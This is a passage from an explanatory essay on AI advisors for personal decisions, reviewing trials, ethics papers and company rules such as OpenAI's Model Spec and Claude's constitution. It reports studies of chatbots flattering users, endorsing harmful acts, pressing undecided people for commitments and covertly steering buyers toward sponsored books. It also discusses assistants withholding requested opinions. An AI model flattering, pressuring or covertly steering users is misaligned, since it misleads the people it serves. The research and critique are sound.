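The agent was also supposed to ask "gently challenging" questions. It did so in 1.2% of its turns, and 55% of participants went through all four activities without one. The rate was 1.1% in the student study, where the instructions hadn't mentioned challenge, so asking for it seems to have made no difference. The human coders often disagreed about which turns counted as challenges, but they agreed that there were very few. The agent did better with instructions that software can check. For example, 72% of its replies kept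 to a limit of two sentences.

The trial hardly tested one of the five steps, arguably the one a form does worst. Models newer than GPT-4o may also be more likely to challenge people.

The agent asked for decisions much more persistently, because each activity's script required one. In the national study, it asked each person for a decision about ten times on average. In 45% of these requests, it also praised one of the options, which is close to recommending it.

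In one exchange, the agent asked a participant whether seeking advice or applying widely was the better way to find a better-paid job. The participant wanted to do both. The agent called that sensible but asked which felt right as a next step, and the participant guessed it would be asking for advice, perhaps the following week. When the agent asked for a decision, about 15% of answers didn't contain one, and it almost always asked again, as it did here. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment. Those commitments averaged 3.8 out of 5 for certainty, about half a point below the others. The journal presented each question once and accepted any answer.

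People who were praised in three-quarters of the agent's turns had much the same results as people who were praised in a quarter of them. Everybody got some praise, so the data can't show how people would have done without any.

### Did pressing people make them doubt?

Nepal and colleagues found that people whom the agent asked to decide more often tended to be more doubtful at the end, after adjusting for age, gender and initial doubt. The standardized effect was 0.25 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.36), much larger than any difference between the agent and the journal. Of 32 such associations, only this one remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

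This doesn't show that the requests caused the doubt. Soh and colleagues randomly assigned people to the agent or the journal, but they didn't randomize the number of requests. The agent asked again when someone failed to choose, so undecided people got more requests. A woman might realize on the second day that she doesn't want to be a nurse after all. She would hesitate and the agent would ask again, but she would report more doubt at the end even without the extra request. Adjusting for her doubt at the start wouldn't solve this, because she wasn't doubtful then.

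Several other results also call for caution:

- The number of repeated requests, which should matter most if pressure is to blame, was not significantly linked to doubt.
- The link fell to 0.13 when Nepal and colleagues left out the planning day, which had the most requests.
- Among the students, it was 0.10 and not significant.
- No link remained a month later.

Pressure also can't explain why people who used the agent ended up less committed, since those who got more requests from it made, if anything, slightly more commitments. Nepal and colleagues call pressure a candidate explanation and hope someone will test it experimentally. Researchers could do this fairly easily by limiting the agent to one request per decision for a random half of users.

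Until then, they suggest that designers have the agent ask once, accept "I'm not sure" as an answer, and never praise an option while asking someone to choose. This is good advice even if pressure turns out to be harmless, because the commitments that followed repeated requests were too weak to be worth much.

### Is more doubt a bad result?

Participants in the national sample were about 25 on average, and some presumably had good reason to doubt their plans. Doubt about a career, like decisional conflict, can rise for the good reason that a person has noticed other options. The agent's users were also more flexible at the end, and a month later they were exploring a broader range of careers. Someone who thinks people settle on careers too young could reasonably call the trial a success for the agent.

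Other results make that harder to believe. If the agent had made people doubtful by making them think harder, they should have explored their commitments in more depth, but they did so slightly less than the people who kept the journal. The doubt doesn't seem to have come from difficult questions either, since the agent asked very few and people who got more of them were no more doubtful. About two-thirds of participants said the study hadn't changed how they thought about themselves. A weaker sense of purpose is also hard to see as a benefit.

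The extra doubt looks more like a small drawback than a sign of better thinking. But nobody checked whether either group's plans suited its members, which would take a year or two of follow-up.

The timing of doubt also matters. If Ruth starts to doubt her plan with three weeks left, she has time to ask the employer about remote work, but doubts that start the night before she has to answer may just make her lose sleep.

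### A coach that people feel answerable to

A second trial had a better result for conversation, though it was more about carrying out goals than choosing them. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomized 517 working adults, mostly in the UK and the US. Everyone set three career goals for the coming month. One group just typed them in. Another first spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions about their background, priorities and what gave them energy. The third group discussed similar topics for about 22 minutes with "Leon", a coach that ran on a version of Claude.

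Two weeks later, participants rated their progress on a 7-point scale. The averages were 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the written questions and 3.02 with no support. Ratings were clearly higher with the coach than with no support, by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference between the coach and the written questions was only 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The difference between the written questions and no support wasn't statistically significant, so the trial doesn't prove that written questions help. The analysis covered only the 323 people who passed the attention checks and came back, and it relied on their own judgments of progress.

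People who talked to Leon, the AI coach, felt more accountable for their goals and set more specific ones than people who answered a written questionnaire. Schimpf and colleagues conclude that conversation mainly adds accountability. That is plausible, since people tend to treat software that talks to them a little like a person. But conversation evidently didn't help much, because Leon's users made hardly any more progress than the questionnaire group.

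The most relevant measure for value-laden choices is self-concordance, the extent to which people pursue goals for their own reasons. The three groups scored about the same on it. Everyone had picked their own goals, which may have left little room for improvement, but the trial gives no sign that talking to an AI helped people find goals that were more truly theirs.

Feeling answerable to someone might help explain the results of both trials. If Ruth has decided to ask for a raise, it may help to feel that somebody will want to know on Friday how it went, but if she is still deciding whether to move, she may experience that feeling as pressure. This is only a guess, because the trials used different models, tasks and measures.

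One small study suggests that conversation with an AI may help people clarify their values. Wen and Ma (2026, *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning*) studied 111 Chinese university students. Guidance from an AI improved students' value clarity, authenticity and sense of agency, while questionnaire prompts improved their "wise reasoning", which usually means things like seeing other people's perspectives and recognizing the limits of what one knows. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so the study is only weak evidence. If the results hold up, they support conversation only in part, because the students who felt clearer about their values weren't the ones whose reasoning improved.

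### Recommending or commenting

An AI can also let the person reason first and then comment on what she has written. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared this with an AI that makes recommendations. They asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to manage a simulated portfolio for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old. Each participant used both, in random order. One AI listed funds to buy or sell, while the other asked for a written plan with reasons and then inserted comments into it. For example, when a participant was choosing between two biotechnology funds, it commented that the funds had different focuses and that holding both would spread the risk.

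| | AI that recommended | AI that commented |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 9 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Felt confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Said it gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Found it helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Preferred it overall | 11 people | 10 people |

The recommendations made people more confident, but fewer of them were satisfied once they saw how their investments had done. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people relied on the recommendations too much, or felt less ownership of the decision and so blamed the AI when their investments did badly. But the researchers had made up the fund prices, and people judge decisions by their outcomes, so satisfaction is weak evidence of how well anyone chose. The gap is only five people, and they didn't test any of the differences for statistical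 significance. Both the comments and the recommendations led people to spread their money more widely, with the comments having a slightly larger effect across countries and the recommendations across sectors.

The interviews are more informative than the percentages. Some people liked that the recommendations gave them something definite to act on, while others felt shut out of their own decision. One participant admitted following the recommendations "without thinking too much about it". With the comments, people who had already worked out a careful plan tended to dismiss criticism or look for sentences that agreed with them. People who were still making up their minds got more from the comments. This suggests Ruth should ask for comments once she has a rough draft of her reasons, before she has settled on a position.

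The investment task is weak evidence about value-laden choices, because the researchers had specified how cautious the imaginary client was. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) includes a choice that did depend on values. Some of its 572 participants had to decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some talked it over with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither kind of conversation changed how much they gave on average, though some people could have become more generous and others less. The experiment varied who the advisor was but not the advisor's role, so it can't show whether questions work better than recommendations.

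### What a conversation adds to a good form

Right after setting their goals, people who had talked to Leon, the AI coach, were much more satisfied than those who had answered written questions, but two weeks later the difference was no longer significant. A conversation can also make a vague answer more specific. Someone might write "I'd like to progress at work" on a form, but a coach can ask what they mean and when they want to achieve it.

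Neither randomized trial shows that people reach better decisions through guided reflection with an AI. In Soh and colleagues' trial, people wrote no more when talking to the agent than when filling in the journal, about 1,400 words each in both cases. The journal also had the advantages of containing no flattery and letting people leave a question open.

The strongest argument for conversation is that an AI can respond to what a particular person has written. If Ruth writes that she will come home every weekend, and two answers later mentions that the new job includes Saturdays, an AI could point out the conflict, which a form can't do. But the agent in the career trial almost never raised that kind of problem. Nepal and colleagues suggest having a second model write one counterargument per session, and counting how many reach the user. Comparing an agent with this addition against a journal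 would be a much fairer test of what conversation can do.

Meanwhile, Ruth could get some of the benefits of both by answering a good set of written questions on her own, then showing an AI her answers and asking what she has missed.

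## Can an AI take over the role of a human advisor?

In the 2010s IBM marketed a program called Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments for people with cancer. Specialists at a New York cancer center trained it. It used details from the patient's medical record to give the doctor a color-coded list: green for recommended treatments, amber for ones to consider and red for ones it advised against. According to *Ethics of medical AI*, by Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, the order depended on disease-free survival, which is how long patients live without the cancer coming back.

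The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued in 2019 that computer rankings of treatments threaten shared decision-making. A patient who would rather have a few comfortable months than a longer, sicker life gets the same list as one who would try anything. The list also looks like a calculated right answer, which hides the need for a value judgment. The doctor can still ask what the patient cares about, but only after the program has put one option at the top.

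In the Emanuels' terms, Watson was paternalistic, since it ranked treatments as if all patients wanted the same thing from them. McDougall proposed "value-flexible" systems, which would rank treatments by each patient's priorities. These systems would be closer to the interpretive doctor.

### Is advice from a machine a threat?

One of Di Nucci's three replies in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* is that Watson is machine learning and not AI. Few people would draw that distinction now that nearly all AI is based on machine learning.

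Di Nucci also argues that software can handle many different patients and values, and is better able to personalize advice than overworked oncologists. This is a good reason to build the kind of system McDougall wants, but not a defense of the one IBM had built. McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, replies that the original argument was never apocalyptic and that these systems bring opportunities as well as risks. On this point the two seem to disagree less than their titles suggest.

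Di Nucci's most important reply is that Watson only advises, while the doctor and patient decide. Doctors put pressure on patients too, so anyone who worries about ranked lists should have worried before computers made them. That is true, but advice can still change many choices, as doctors' recommendations do. Di Nucci and colleagues later describe a continuum from giving Watson very little control to giving it full control. A busy doctor who always accepts the top option on the list is close to giving Watson full control, even if the hospital calls the program "decision support".

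Di Nucci's last worry is that adding patients' values could make the program's advice opaque and no longer purely medical. The worry about opacity is fair. If the program combines the odds and the patient's priorities into one ranking, her doctor may not be able to tell which of the two put surgery first. But no ranking of treatments is purely medical, because putting survival ahead of comfort is a value judgment. The program could show the odds separately, then let the patient change her priorities and see whether the order changes.

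*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* explains why patients need to see the reasoning behind an AI's advice. Alice wants to live long enough to see her granddaughter born, even if treatment makes her miserable. Her doctor might assume that a program designed to maximize life-years suits her, but the program might recommend palliative care if it estimates that chemotherapy won't give her enough time. If the program gives no reasons, neither Alice nor her doctor can tell whether its advice fits what she wants, even if it does.

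IBM advertised how often Watson agreed with doctors. In an Indian study that disclosed IBM funding, agreement was 96.4% for lung cancer and 81.0% for colon cancer. The researchers used a generous definition of agreement, counting any case where the doctors' choice was in Watson's green or amber sections. More importantly for a value-laden choice, agreement with doctors doesn't show that the advice suits the patient.

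Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest a better test, borrowed from research on decision aids, which is to measure how well patients' choices match their values (values-choice congruence) when their doctors use Watson. They also distinguish two ways Watson could affect autonomy. How it presents its results may affect how patients decide, while how it produces its knowledge may affect their practical autonomy, roughly their ability to act on what they decide.

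Congruence is a sensible test as long as researchers ask patients about their values before the patients see the ranking. A patient who has already seen a green label may report values that match it.

### Applying someone's principles or questioning them

Philosophers have proposed two different AI advisors for moral decisions. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes software that applies the user's own principles. Savulescu had earlier defended doctors who argue for what they think is best, but this advisor mostly leaves the choice of values to the user.

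The user first gives the software some moral criteria. Many people can't state theirs, so the software can also infer a set of rules from their answers to questions about what is right in various situations. It then gathers the relevant facts and ranks the options by how well each fits those rules. For example, a diner who cares about animals may want a restaurant that serves only vegetarian food or humanely raised meat. The diner could look this up but usually won't have the time, and may be misled by a restaurant's name or the color of its sign.

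This software is modeled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", who knows all the facts, has no stake in the matter, feels no passion about it and is always consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same answer, whereas the artificial advisor tells users what they ought to do given their own principles. The advisor could also take account of other people's values when a choice affects them, so Ruth's partner could enter his own.

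This advisor is mainly interpretive, because it recommends the option that fits the user's values, but it also takes on parts of other roles. Giubilini and Savulescu would have a panel of experts add "moral filters", so that it never advises killing or stealing, whatever the user's principles. They also hope it might even become a "persuader", which would make it deliberative.

The main objection is that an advisor like this does the user's thinking for her. A researcher told Nautilus, a science magazine, that such systems are controversial because they won't improve people's capacity to make their own decisions. Giubilini and Savulescu partly answer this with the example of a user who enters utilitarian principles and is told to give half her income to charity. She may find this too much, and settle on a third or give up utilitarianism. Either way, the advice has made her think about her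 principles. However, this works only if the advice surprises her. Landes and colleagues found that people tend to follow moral advice when nothing about it looks wrong, so an advisor that usually gave plausible answers might rarely make them reflect.

The software would also be less useful to Ruth than to the diner, who already knows what he wants and needs only facts. If Ruth enters "put family first", the software still has to work out whether that means staying with her partner or earning more to support her parents. If it asks her how much each matters, she still has to solve the hardest part of the problem herself.

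The other proposal is a "Socratic" assistant. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) first reject a more extreme idea, in which a machine makes moral decisions and people obey it. They object that people disagree about which ethical theory the machine should use, that its designers might build their own interests into it, and that it could malfunction. They also argue that it would stop moral progress. A machine built on nineteenth-century opinion would have preserved that century's views on slavery and women, and today's opinions may contain equally bad mistakes.

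Lara and Deckers also argue that a computer can't be a moral agent, because it lacks emotional sensitivity and can only apply criteria that someone specified in advance. In their example, a man called Geoff is about to cook some unfamiliar animals that look like mussels when the animals say "cook me". Geoff might be moved to reconsider, but they expect a computer to go on treating the animals as mussels. This part of their argument is weaker now, because current language models can discuss situations that nobody planned for and would very likely notice that the talking animals raise a new moral question. A model may or may not feel anything for the animals, but an advisor may not need such feelings to point out the problem.

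The Socratic assistant would instead develop people's moral judgment through dialogue. Lara (2021) argues in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that AI can improve on human moral teaching only if it helps people reflect and decide for themselves, rather than trying to influence their behavior directly. Like the deliberative doctor, the assistant aims to get people to examine their values, but it asks questions where the doctor would argue and recommend. It therefore offers guided reflection, which is only part of the interpretive role.

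The main objection to a Socratic assistant is that it may leave people where they started. Someone who has gone over her values for weeks may need another person's view more than another question. The hope that Socratic questioning will improve people's judgment also needs evidence, and the trials of guided reflection have been discouraging so far. An assistant that challenged people more than the agent in the career trial did might do better, but it would have to keep asking difficult questions of people who can end the conversation at any time.

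The two designs could work together. Ruth could answer the Socratic questions first, then use the other advisor to check which option fits her answers.

### How far is a chatbot like a doctor?

The Emanuels' roles were written for doctors, and some of their arguments depend on features of doctors that an AI may lack, such as professional duty. According to *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, to trust a doctor with a shared decision, patients need the doctor to understand why a treatment may be needed, have good reason to trust the evidence, understand the trade-offs, and explain them in a way that lets the patient take part. Doctors are responsible for making sure this happens.

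A patient can sue a doctor who hides a serious risk, as Jerry Canterbury did, or complain to the body that licenses doctors. Chatbots are not licensed, and while a developer may be liable for bad advice in some cases, the law on this is much less settled. This weaker accountability matters most for the paternalistic role, because a person who lets an advisor decide what is good for her needs to be able to hold that advisor responsible for the result. It matters less for an informative advisor whose facts she can check. Ruth's friends have no professional duties either, but they risk losing her trust if they advise her carelessly.

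Doctors don't necessarily know the person better than an AI does. A cancer specialist can examine a patient and see her hesitate, but may know almost nothing about her life. An AI can read three pages about Ruth's relationship and may remember what she said last month. But it usually gets only her side, and it can't see that her partner goes quiet whenever she mentions the job. An old friend has a large advantage over both the doctor and the AI, especially in the deliberative role.

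An AI advisor's clearest advantage is time. A chatbot can spend two hours on a question at midnight and start again the next day, so the interpretive role is much more practical for it than for a rushed doctor. It is also cheap enough for people who can't afford a professional, and it can explain the same survival figures six times without impatience. Di Nucci and colleagues note that delegating work to software can help even when the software is no better than a doctor, because it may give doctors more time with patients.

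But extra time and information don't guarantee better decisions. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* finds that the evidence supports "cautious interest" but not a general claim that AI improves shared decision-making. It describes a review of 26 studies in which patients often found AI decision aids understandable and useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information, missing risk factors and bias.

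The Emanuels trusted a deliberative doctor partly because patients can choose a doctor whose values they share. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine something similar for software, such as a Catholic version for people who want to be good Catholics but aren't sure what that requires. But most people who ask a chatbot about their lives use one of a few general-purpose models, which they probably chose for other reasons. Ruth can tell the model what she believes and ask it to advise her accordingly, but this doesn't remove whatever leanings it already has. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, chatbots from three companies all shifted people's values in the same direction, so switching between them wouldn't have helped.

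Any leaning also matters more because there are few models. Suppose that one in a hundred of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week faced a value-laden choice. If a slight leaning in the model changed one in a hundred of those choices, it would change 30,000 a week, and no single person would have reason to notice.

This is a strong argument against a deliberative AI that promotes its own ranking of values, even a good one. Lara and Deckers point out that moral progress needs disagreement, and millions of people who hear the same argument from the same source may disagree less. On the other hand, a developer that finds a leaning can correct it for everyone at once, which is impossible with thousands of surgeons. But somebody has to look for the leaning, and the developer has to want to fix it.

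### An advisor that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is one leaning that researchers have measured. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a 2026 study in *Science*, led by the computer scientist Myra Cheng, that tested 11 language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The researchers gave the models questions from existing collections of personal advice and 2,000 prompts based on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose posts where the consensus among other users was that the poster was in the wrong.

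On these two sets, the models endorsed the user 49% more often than humans did. On a third set, which described harmful acts such as deceit and lawbreaking, they endorsed the behavior 47% of the time. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the models, because the researchers chose the Reddit posts that people had condemned, and strangers on Reddit may be stricter than a friend would be. Still, an advisor that often sides with people when nearly everyone else thinks they are wrong is not much of a check on their judgment.

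The models rarely said outright that a user was right. One user asked a model whether it was wrong to have deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but said it seemed to come from a sincere wish to understand the relationship.

The researchers then had more than 2,400 people chat with sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs, either about prepared dilemmas or about conflicts from their own lives. After talking to the sycophantic AI, people were more convinced that they were right and said they were less likely to apologize or make amends. They also trusted its responses more and were more inclined to return to it with similar questions. They rated the two kinds of AI as equally objective, so they apparently couldn't tell when one was flattering them.

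Most of these cases were about who had behaved badly, which isn't quite Ruth's question, but her choice also involves someone the AI hasn't heard from. If she writes that her partner is being selfish about the move, a sycophantic advisor may agree and tell her that she deserves someone who supports her ambitions.

Sycophancy damages the interpretive role most. An interpretive advisor should find out what Ruth values, including things she would rather not admit, but a sycophantic one takes whatever she seems to want that evening and restates it more eloquently. If it asked whether it understood her, she would probably say yes, and both of them would be wrong. Sycophancy also makes the deliberative role almost impossible, because a deliberative advisor has to be willing to disagree. An informative advisor is less vulnerable, though it could still select the facts that the user hopes to hear.

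Developers can make AI models less sycophantic. Cheng's team did this by modifying models, and found that even telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical. But users preferred the version that flattered them, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep it. Doctors may also be tempted to please patients, but their professional standards sometimes require them to give bad news.

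### An advisor with something to sell

Developers can also make money by steering users toward particular products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well this works on 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person chose one book from a catalog of about 5,500. The researchers had secretly labeled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better than the others. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

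| How the store promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

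Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The reported score is the average across people. By chance, about 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book.

People chose sponsored books about as often with a chatbot as with a search page, unless the researchers had told the chatbot to promote those books. In that case, nearly three times as many people chose one as with the search page. Adding a warning and labels reduced the share who did by about 6 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. The five models were about equally persuasive, so people couldn't have protected themselves by picking a different one.

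People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. The models also praised the sponsored books, but this predicted sales less well. Without any instruction to hide what it was doing, the chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. The models chose these tactics, so the experiment doesn't prove that the tactics caused the sales. But readers would find them hard to detect, because a flat description can still be accurate.

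At the end, people could keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction. But readers may have been happy with any of several decent novels. Either way, people's satisfaction with their choice didn't show that they had been steered. When the researchers explained the experiment, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by only about 1 point, possibly by chance, in the search group.

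A book is a low-stakes purchase, and people may resist more when choosing a treatment or a city. Doctors can have financial interests too, for example when they earn more by operating. But the experiment still raises a problem for the informative role, which might have seemed the safest one to give an AI, because the user relies on an informative advisor to describe every option fairly. If Ruth's prospective employer ran the chatbot, she could get four lively paragraphs on the new city and one accurate but dull sentence on staying where she is.

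Salvi and colleagues suggest requiring companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial goals and having independent auditors check the instructions given to models. Labels alone would be much easier to introduce, but they hardly worked in this experiment.

### Does it help if the AI knows the user?

An AI that remembers its users might seem better suited to the interpretive role, or more dangerous because users would grow attached to it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, tested some of these effects by having 992 people talk to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. For one group, the AI used summaries of the earlier conversations. For another, it used each person's answers to a long questionnaire about their life and personality. A third group got no personalization.

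People noticed the personalization, but it had little effect on most of what the researchers measured. All three groups felt closer to the AI as the days went by and came to see it as more competent and useful, at about the same rate. Personalization didn't make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance or to regret what they had shared.

After the first conversation, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the AI's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people find it presumptuous when a stranger already seems to know them. But on the first day the memory group's AI had no earlier conversations to remember, only instructions to personalize, so the way it talked may have put people off more than anything it knew about them. The questionnaire group became more receptive over the week and largely caught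 up.

By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert, and they were least comfortable asking an acquaintance. That could help an interpretive advisor, since people may tell it things they would hide from someone they know. But in the memory group and the group without personalization, people also became less comfortable asking other humans. Those whose AI used the questionnaire didn't show this drop, perhaps because an advisor that recites facts from a form feels more like a machine. Everyone in the study talked to an AI, so we can't tell how people's comfort would have changed without one.

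If the drop is real, it weakens the case for a deliberative AI in particular, because Ruth may discuss her values less with people who know her well. Her sister might tell her she has made this mistake before. The AI might also remember the mistake if Ruth had mentioned it, but it would have to be willing to bring it up.

The study also didn't test whether personalized advice fitted people's values better, which is the main reason to want personalization. Akbulut and colleagues point out that a sycophantic model with access to someone's worldview could tailor its advice to agree with that worldview. They didn't vary how sycophantic the AI was, so the combined effect of personalization and sycophancy hasn't yet been measured.

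## What are deployed assistants told to do, and what do they do?

How a developer trains an AI partly determines whether it flatters Ruth, recommends an option or only asks her questions. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents describing the behavior they want, and Microsoft released its own in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

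In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that when someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer". It should ask questions and weigh the pros and cons with the user. OpenAI called this "guiding—not deciding".

This is guided reflection with some of the informative role added. ChatGPT would help the user think but would not take the interpretive doctor's last step of saying which option seems to fit.

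Earlier that year, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made the model too agreeable, which helps to explain the policy. An agreeable model will tend to give people the verdict they are already leaning toward, so it may be safer for it to give none. OpenAI also said that it judges ChatGPT by whether people do what they came to do and whether they come back. Whether people come back is a poor check on advice, since people in Cheng's experiments were more inclined to return to the AI that flattered them.

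### The rules in the Model Spec

In October 2025, OpenAI added a similar rule to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI (2025) illustrates many of the rules with an approved reply and a rejected one.

| What the user asks | Approved reply | Rejected reply | Closest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to break up with a man the user may no longer like | Only the user can decide. When did things start to change? | Yes, because asking the question means it's over | Guided reflection |
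| Whether to adopt a dog or go to a breeder | Good and bad points of each | Adoption is better, mainly on ethical grounds | Informative |
| Whether to buy a company's stock | No direct advice, but an offer to make the case for and against. Index funds suit most people better | A refusal that offers no help | Informative, with a hint of a recommendation |
| To be argued out of the view that taxes are bad | Arguments for taxes | A refusal to persuade anyone | Close to deliberative, but only on request |

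The break-up example gives limited guidance on whether an assistant should recommend a choice. The rejected reply is bad advice even if recommendations are acceptable, because its reasoning implies that everyone who has ever wondered about leaving a partner should leave. OpenAI doesn't show what the model should do when someone has described six years of a relationship in detail and wants an honest opinion.

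Every rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority. The weakest rules are "guidelines", which the model can drop if the context suggests the user wants something else. OpenAI wrote that it puts as many rules as possible at this level to "avoid being paternalistic". But the break-up example is in a section at the strongest level, "root", which no user or developer can override. A firm rule makes sense for the section's main purpose, which is to stop the model from replacing human company. Applied to advice, it would mean that Ruth couldn't waive the rule however often she said she wanted an opinion.

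OpenAI also forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Steering includes hiding relevant facts, emphasizing them selectively and refusing to discuss controversial topics. OpenAI forbids this because it considers forming opinions a core part of autonomy and identity. On moral questions such as euthanasia, the model should normally explain the main views without taking a stance, but it should plainly condemn things like slavery. OpenAI acknowledges that some people will find this neutrality offensive, but says an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

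This protects Ruth less well when she uses another company's app. OpenAI lets outside developers replace the neutral default, and gives the example of a developer who has the model oppose affirmative action. It acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A recruitment firm might therefore build a chatbot that favors accepting job offers, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI doesn't allow outside customization that would keep users from forming informed opinions. It also says it intends to optimize replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

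According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a December 2025 version of the rules added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model offers safer alternatives and encourages teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. This is more protective than the approach to adults. An August 2026 version clarified how models should handle false premises, which matters to someone like Ruth if she has mistaken her gross salary for take-home pay.

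### The October 2026 version

OpenAI rewrote much of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand human intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't cover. The new version's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

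Constantin reports that OpenAI's GPT can take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. A year earlier, when a user insisted that the model pick a side in a debate, OpenAI's approved reply was to flip an imaginary coin.

The new version also has a passage on paternalism, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it would be substituting its own judgment for the user's. GPT should still consider how the user might respond if she had more time to think or noticed facts she had overlooked. It can point out, for example, that she might regret sending an angry email, or that the harder choice may better serve her deeper commitments. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

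That is a sensible limit on what Ben-Moshe calls internal paternalism, overruling a person in the name of her own deeper values. If Ruth asks GPT to draft an acceptance email tonight, it could remind her that an hour ago she said she couldn't bear to see her partner only at weekends. If she still wants the email, GPT should write it. This is closer to the full interpretive role than the August 2025 statement was, because GPT is allowed to tell her how an option fits with what she cares about.

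Mowshowitz thinks the new version is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor a human reader learns what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The break-up example from 2025 has the same fault.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior the company wants from its general-access models, and is the final authority on both. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read and uses it in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules of action.

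In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, including decisions Claude wouldn't make, and to care about their long-term well-being. When the two conflict over a legal activity that endangers only the user, Claude should generally favor autonomy. Anthropic regards paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. It wants Claude's advice to be frank and suited to the person's situation, not vague just to avoid controversy.

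Anthropic is also wary of Claude's influence on how people think, so it asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, encourage independent thinking and be careful about promoting its own views. As a test for manipulation, Anthropic suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

Together, these instructions describe an interpretive advisor who may also make an open recommendation. This is close to Quill and Brody's doctor, who asks about a patient's goals and then says what he would do. But Anthropic's aims can conflict, because a frank answer such as "I'd turn it down" also promotes a view. Anthropic mostly leaves Claude to judge when frankness should take priority. Given Anthropic's warning about one-sided accounts, Claude should also ask what Ruth's partner thinks before it gives her frank advice.

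### Is it paternalistic to withhold an answer?

Someone who asks whether to leave her boyfriend is asking for an opinion. If the advisor has one but withholds it for her own good, the advisor seems to be deciding what kind of help she should want.

Declining to give an opinion probably isn't paternalism by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, because it doesn't interfere with anything she does. She can still leave him, stay, or ask her sister. But the motive can be paternalistic. Tsai objects to persuasion that comes from concern mixed with distrust of the other person's reasoning, and a company that withholds answers because people might follow them too readily has a similar attitude.

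The distrust has some basis, since people in Luettgau and colleagues' study followed consequential advice about as often as minor suggestions. Friends' advice can be just as persuasive, though, and few people think friends should stop giving it. The better argument for treating an AI differently from a friend is that one model advises so many people.

But some people have nobody else to ask. If an assistant tells them "Only you can decide what's right for you", that is true, but they presumably knew it already, and they may feel as abandoned as the patients Pilnick describes. An AI avoids most of this problem if it asks a few questions first and then answers if the user still wants it to. The objection is much stronger against a rule that users can't waive, so OpenAI's decision to let GPT take a side on request is an improvement.

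### Whose idea of autonomy?

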